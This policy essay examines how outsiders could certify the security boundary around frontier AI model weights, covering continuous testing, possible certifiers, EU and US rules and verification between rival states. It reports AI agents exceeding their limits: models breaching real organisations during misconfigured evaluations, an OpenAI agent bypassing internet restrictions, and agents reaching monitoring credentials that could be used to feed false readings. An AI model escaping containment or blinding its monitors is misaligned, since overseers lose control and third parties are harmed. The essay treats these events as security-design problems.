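Anthropic had a similar problem with a simpler cause. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest of them in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public therefore learned of the earliest case at least three months later. "Misconfigured" suggests that the intended boundary was sound but was set up wrongly. If so, a simple test before each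 run, such as trying to contact an outside computer from inside, might have found the fault. Axios reports that Meta's models also broke into real systems during testing.

On 20 September, after the Hugging Face attack, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past restrictions on internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run, and by 25 September it had announced a wider pause in work with its most capable models. The public account came much faster than Anthropic's had. The incident shows why testers have to look for new routes after a repair, as well as retry the old one.

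### Testing once and testing continuously

A yearly test shows the state of the boundary only on the day of the test. If somebody opens a connection by mistake and it stays open for 30 days, a one-day test at a random time of year has about an 8 per cent chance of falling in that period. A program inside the boundary that tries to reach the internet every hour would find the same mistake within an hour, provided it tries the connection that is open.

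Gekker and colleagues therefore recommend continuous checks alongside periodic audits. They expect that software could soon check who has access to the weights and whether the infrastructure is configured correctly. Automatic checks of a model's behaviour may be years away. For human oversight, they point to US nuclear power plants, where the regulator keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every site. Inspectors who work on site all year can see repairs, staff shortages and workarounds that a scheduled visitor would miss.

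For Enclave A, a sensible schedule would depend on how quickly each claim can become false:

| Frequency | Test |
|---|---|
| Every hour | Try forbidden connections from inside, and submit an unsigned program |
| Every week | Flood the limiter through a test port, and compare the cables with the plan |
| After every change to a rack | Repeat the shielding measurement |
| Once a year | Bring in a new red team with different starting access |

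Automatic tests only check for problems that somebody has already thought of. An hourly connection test would probably have shown that OpenAI's test environment was closed until the agents found a way out. Red teams are slow and expensive, but they can find new problems, and the operator can then add checks for these to the hourly tests. Monitoring can also catch problems that nobody thought to test for, if someone acts on what it shows. In OpenAI's case, warning signs had appeared weeks before the attack.

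The equipment for continuous testing needs protection too. The 956 secrets that OpenAI's agents could read included sensor credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios. An intruder with such credentials may be able to send the tool false readings that hide a break-in from the operator. If a certificate relies on continuous monitoring, the monitor is part of the trusted computing base, and the red team should be allowed to attack it.

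## Who could certify an AI developer's boundary

Even if a developer documents its boundary and tests it every hour, an outsider still has to certify it. That outsider must understand both AI clusters and state attackers, be free to refuse certification, have access to much of the information a spy would want, and decide before the system changes again. No existing body does all of this well.

### Four possible certifiers

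The table compares four arrangements from other fields. The entries are judgements, since nobody has yet tried any of these arrangements on a boundary around frontier weights.

| Certifier | Competence | Independence | Access to secrets | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private laboratories under a public validator, as for cryptographic modules | Strong on devices with a written specification, weak on whole sites | The developer pays, but a public body reviews the report | Designs and source code of the part under test | Months to more than a year |
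| Government accreditation, as for rooms that hold state secrets | Strong on buildings, vetting and foreign spies, with little practice on AI clusters | Independent of the developer, though the government may be its customer | Cleared staff who can use secret intelligence | Slow at first, and again after building work |
| Audit firms | Strong on procedures and records, weak on chips | The client chooses and pays | Interviews and samples of records | Weeks to months |
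| Resident inspectors, as at US nuclear plants | Broad, with specialists on call | Public employees who may grow close to the staff | Standing access to the whole site | Hours to days |

Laboratories are well suited to testing the parts of an enclave that rarely change. A laboratory could test the outbound limiter in the imaginary Enclave A much as it tests an encryption module. To certify the whole enclave, the public validator would need a standard to check the laboratory's report against, and nobody has finished one.

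Government accreditors know the most about state attackers. But a company that wants an accredited room for intelligence secrets normally needs a government agency as its sponsor, because the secrets belong to the government. An AI developer without classified contracts has no sponsor. Outsiders also learn little more from accreditation than whether the developer passed, and a government that wants to use the model has a reason to approve the developer quickly.

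Audit firms could start soonest, because they already examine many technology companies. But if an auditor samples 25 requests for access to the weights and finds that two people approved each one, as the rule requires, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 11 per cent of all requests broke the rule. That may be enough assurance for expense claims, but a thief could steal the weights with a single improper request.

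Resident inspectors could notice a new cable on the day somebody laid it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors stay at one plant, because people who work beside the staff for years may come to share their outlook. Inspectors with standing access would also be attractive targets for bribery or blackmail, so they belong in the trusted computing base. They should be able to look at everything in Enclave A but not approve a program or raise the outbound limit.

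A workable scheme would probably combine these. Laboratories could test the limiter and key store, a government agency could accredit the building, and residents could watch the daily changes. One body would still have to be responsible for the whole certificate, and the residents' agency seems the natural choice because it would see how the parts fit together.

### Accreditation by the company itself

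Under the draft SL5 standard, the company's own security officer accredits buildings, rather than any of these certifiers. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification gives "meaningful security assurance" compared with government accreditation.

The choice is practical because the officer knows the site, can decide in a day and needs no new law. There also seems to be no government programme that accredits rooms for a private company's AI secrets, so a draft that required government accreditation would have left developers with nowhere to apply.

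The officer has a conflict of interest because they work for the people who want the enclave to open. If a refusal leaves 20,000 accelerators idle, and each would cost $2 an hour to rent, every day of delay costs about $960,000. An honest officer may still refuse, but an outsider can't tell a careful approval from one given under pressure.

The US aviation regulator delegated part of the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators found that the regulator had not fully understood a flight-control system involved in both crashes. Gekker and colleagues cite the oversight of the 737 MAX as evidence that written standards alone cannot prevent failures. The SL5 draft provides for less oversight than Boeing had, because it puts nobody above the security officer.

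Thiergart and colleagues have a similar doubt about screening staff. Their draft sorts people into five sensitivity levels, from baseline checks at the lowest to interviews with the person and verified references at the top two. They describe this as the closest a private company can feasibly get to government clearance, and ask whether it is enough without government help, such as classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. They also leave open how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard, and whether the monitoring they want is feasible in states with strict rules, such as California and Illinois.

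Under the draft's escort rule, the company logs everything an escorted visitor does. This is a sensible precaution against spies, but it would also let the company see which weaknesses an outside assessor is looking for. To prevent that, an assessor would need either clearance to work unescorted or an escort from another organisation.

The officer's signature would be more credible if the officer reported to the board instead of the head of research and an outside assessor had to countersign.

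### Paying and finding assessors

Developers will probably pay for certification whichever system a government chooses. US nuclear plants pay for their own regulation through fees, but unlike a company that hires its own auditor, they can't choose or dismiss their inspectors.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid matters a great deal. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues arranged for some factories to get randomly assigned auditors, who were paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had their work rechecked at random. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the legal limit, and their factories went on to pollute less. Measuring smoke is simpler than assessing an enclave, but the arrangement would be easy to copy.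 Developers would pay into a fund, and a public body would assign the assessor.

Financial auditing has rules against other conflicts. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, required the partners in charge of audits to rotate, and created a board to oversee auditors. Gekker and colleagues want similar protections for AI security, including separation of audit and advisory work, rotation of assessors, outside reviews of audit quality, and government authority to make spot checks. Some of these rules would restrict Irregular, the audit firm where three of the group work.

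Strict independence is hard when few people are qualified. If only three firms can assess an enclave, and one helped design it while another did the last assessment, only one is left. An assessor needs to know AI systems, attacks on machine learning and the methods of state attackers. Gekker and colleagues consider this expertise so scarce that training more people has to come first. The workforce needn't be large, since two residents at each of 20 sites would be 40 people, plus substitutes. But many of the best candidates probably work for AI developers, which can pay far more than a public agency.

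Confidentiality is another common reason for keeping assessors out. Gekker and colleagues propose cleared assessors, tiered disclosure and strict rules for handling data, but argue that trade secrets should not limit what an assessor may examine, especially in high-risk systems. This seems right for a custody certificate, because any server the developer keeps off limits might hold a copy of the weights.

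### What European law requires

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, imposes a direct legal duty to protect models. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The accompanying explanation, on the European Commission's *Recital 115* page, extends this duty "if appropriate" to the model's entire lifecycle, but neither text sets criteria that a tester could measure.

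Providers can help show that they comply by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Each signatory must set a Security Goal that names the attackers its protections should stop. The goal must cover insiders and non-state outside attackers, plus any others the company expects, such as states. The minimum therefore covers similar types of attackers to RAND's OC3, which includes crime syndicates and insiders, though the Code gives no budget or team size.

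The Code is much more concrete about the weights themselves. For unreleased models, its measures include:

- a register of every device and location that stores weights
- alerts when somebody copies weights to an unmanaged device
- encryption with at least 256-bit security during storage and transport
- decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that doesn't keep its contents
- trusted execution environments "as appropriate"
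- limits on the rate of output, as one way to make theft harder

The register would be especially useful to a tester checking a claim about erasure, such as Enclave A's. A signatory may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, so a tester would need to judge whether the replacement is equivalent.

The whole security commitment no longer applies to a model less capable than one anybody can download. This is reasonable, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

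The Code's requirements for outside checks are weaker for security than for model behaviour. Signatories have to use independent evaluators for behaviour unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. For security, they need regular independent reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate, and the Code largely leaves that judgement to them. A company with a large security department could therefore conclude that it needs no outside review.

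A company that signs the Code sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the Security Goal, explains how the protections meet it, and includes any available reports from outside security reviews. It also covers how far the protections follow relevant standards or guidance, such as RAND's 2024 report on weights, but the Code doesn't require any of RAND's levels. The company can black out parts of the AI Office's copy only if national security laws allow it. If weights are stolen in a serious breach, the company must report it within five days of learning that the model was involved.

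This gives the AI Office more information than a customer will see, but reading a report doesn't test the boundary. The report is also due only when the model goes on the market, so a model kept for a company's own research, which is the main case in the SL5 draft, might never require one.

### American laws and promises

No US federal law appears to set a security standard for model weights in general. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of advanced chips and the weights of the most powerful closed models. In May 2025, just before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

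State lawmakers have been more active. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. As under the European Code, the company largely chooses its own protections. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. How useful these are for weight security will depend on the standard auditors use. If they check a developer only against its own framework, it can pass with weak protections as long as the framework promises nothing stronger.

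The California bill AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state, and another, SB 813, proposed that the state recognise private bodies to certify developers. Enrolment would help clients find out who an auditor is and whether others have complained about them, but it would not show that the auditor can find a hidden route out of a training cluster.

The latest promises are voluntary and not legally enforceable. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. An external auditor could improve on self-accreditation, but only if the auditor has a standard for weight security and the company can't replace an auditor who applies it strictly.

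Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to commit his company to hosting embedded outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators work on site, as resident nuclear inspectors do. But the inspectors work for an agency that can shut down a reactor, while a company can end an arrangement it entered voluntarily. The evaluators would need permission to test the security boundary as well as the models.

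### Which schemes could reach SL4 or SL5

A compliance scheme can aim at SL4 or SL5 only if its requirements are meant to stop state attackers. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study based on seven US compliance schemes and on interviews, compares four options.

| Option | Who checks | Sanctions | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
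|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards set by law | A new federal institute, with inspections and its own penetration tests | Penalties, suspension of operations | High | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | Outside assessors | Loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry consortium | Outside auditors, then a committee | Loss of the certificate, public notice | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
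| Voluntary cooperation with government | No formal scheme | None | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are judgements, but the reasoning behind them is plausible. A developer that dislikes the rules for federal sales can give up the contracts, and a consortium with strict requirements may lose members. Of the three formal schemes, only standards set by law are explicitly meant to protect against states, so they are the best candidate for SL4 or SL5. Even voluntary cooperation could help with the SL5 draft, because Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers access to the government's penetration testers and staff vetting.

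NIST is working on control overlays for several uses of AI, including AI development, which would give auditors a common list of protections. A developer could not claim SL4 or SL5 just by following an overlay, because an overlay doesn't show which attackers its protections will stop. That claim would also require additions like those in the SL5 draft, along with tests.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) are closer to what an audit firm could use now. They call for independent assessments at least once a year and for auditors to confirm that training environments are in scope. The scope check is valuable because a company can be certified for its office network but not its training cluster.

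For weights, the auditor checks that the developer signs every checkpoint and verifies the signature whenever a model changes hands or loads from storage. The developer must also compare fingerprints at least annually and log access to the weights. The signature check at loading matters more than the annual comparison, which alone could leave tampering unnoticed for most of a year. Neither check detects a thief who only reads a file, because reading doesn't change its fingerprint or signature. The log can reveal such a theft only if the thief can't avoid or alter it.

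The Cloud Security Alliance also lists existing audit and ISO reports as evidence of independent assessment. These reports show that ordinary protections exist and that staff use them, which is a sound basis for the lower security levels. However, they do not establish that the boundary could resist a hundred specialists working for a year, as SL4 would require, let alone an SL5 attacker.

### Certificates between rival states

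If the United States and China each promised to keep its most dangerous models inside guarded sites, neither would accept a certificate from the other's testing laboratory as proof. Members of the Common Criteria arrangement recognise one another's certificates, but mostly at lower assurance levels, and China and Russia are not members.

The two states wouldn't trust each other's chips either. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied building. Attestation doesn't solve this, because it relies on a signing key that the chip maker normally controls. Gekker and colleagues suggest that their proposed secure weight module could support international agreements, but acknowledge that it might need a different key arrangement. The two states might have to share control of the keys, so that neither could sign a false attestation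 alone.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining evidence from six largely independent layers. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protections. If each layer had a 30 per cent chance of missing a violation and the layers were truly independent, all six would miss it about once in 1,400 cases. Much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced serious attack. The study also concentrates on how states use their chips rather than on whether a thief could copy the weights.

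The outbound limiter may be the easiest part of a custody certificate for rivals to share, because it can be simple and needs no access to the weights. For nuclear arms control, researchers have built instruments that measure a warhead and show only a green or red light, so an inspector learns whether the warhead matches its declaration but not how it works. Similarly, a sealed box on an enclave's outgoing cable could show green while the flow stays under the agreed limit.

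The host would worry that the box hides a transmitter, and the visiting inspectors would worry that it is rigged to always show a green light. The host could therefore build 20 identical boxes and let the inspectors choose one at random to install and ten others to take home and dismantle. Those ten would contain no secrets because they would never have been near the weights. If dismantling a rigged box always exposes it, the host has at most a 5 per cent chance of getting one installed undetected, and it gets that chance by rigging only one box.

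This would give both states a limiter they had reason to trust, but the light would stay green even if the host laid a second cable or sent out a drive by courier. Ruling that out would require inspectors to walk through the building, and they would work for the state that the boundary is meant to keep out.
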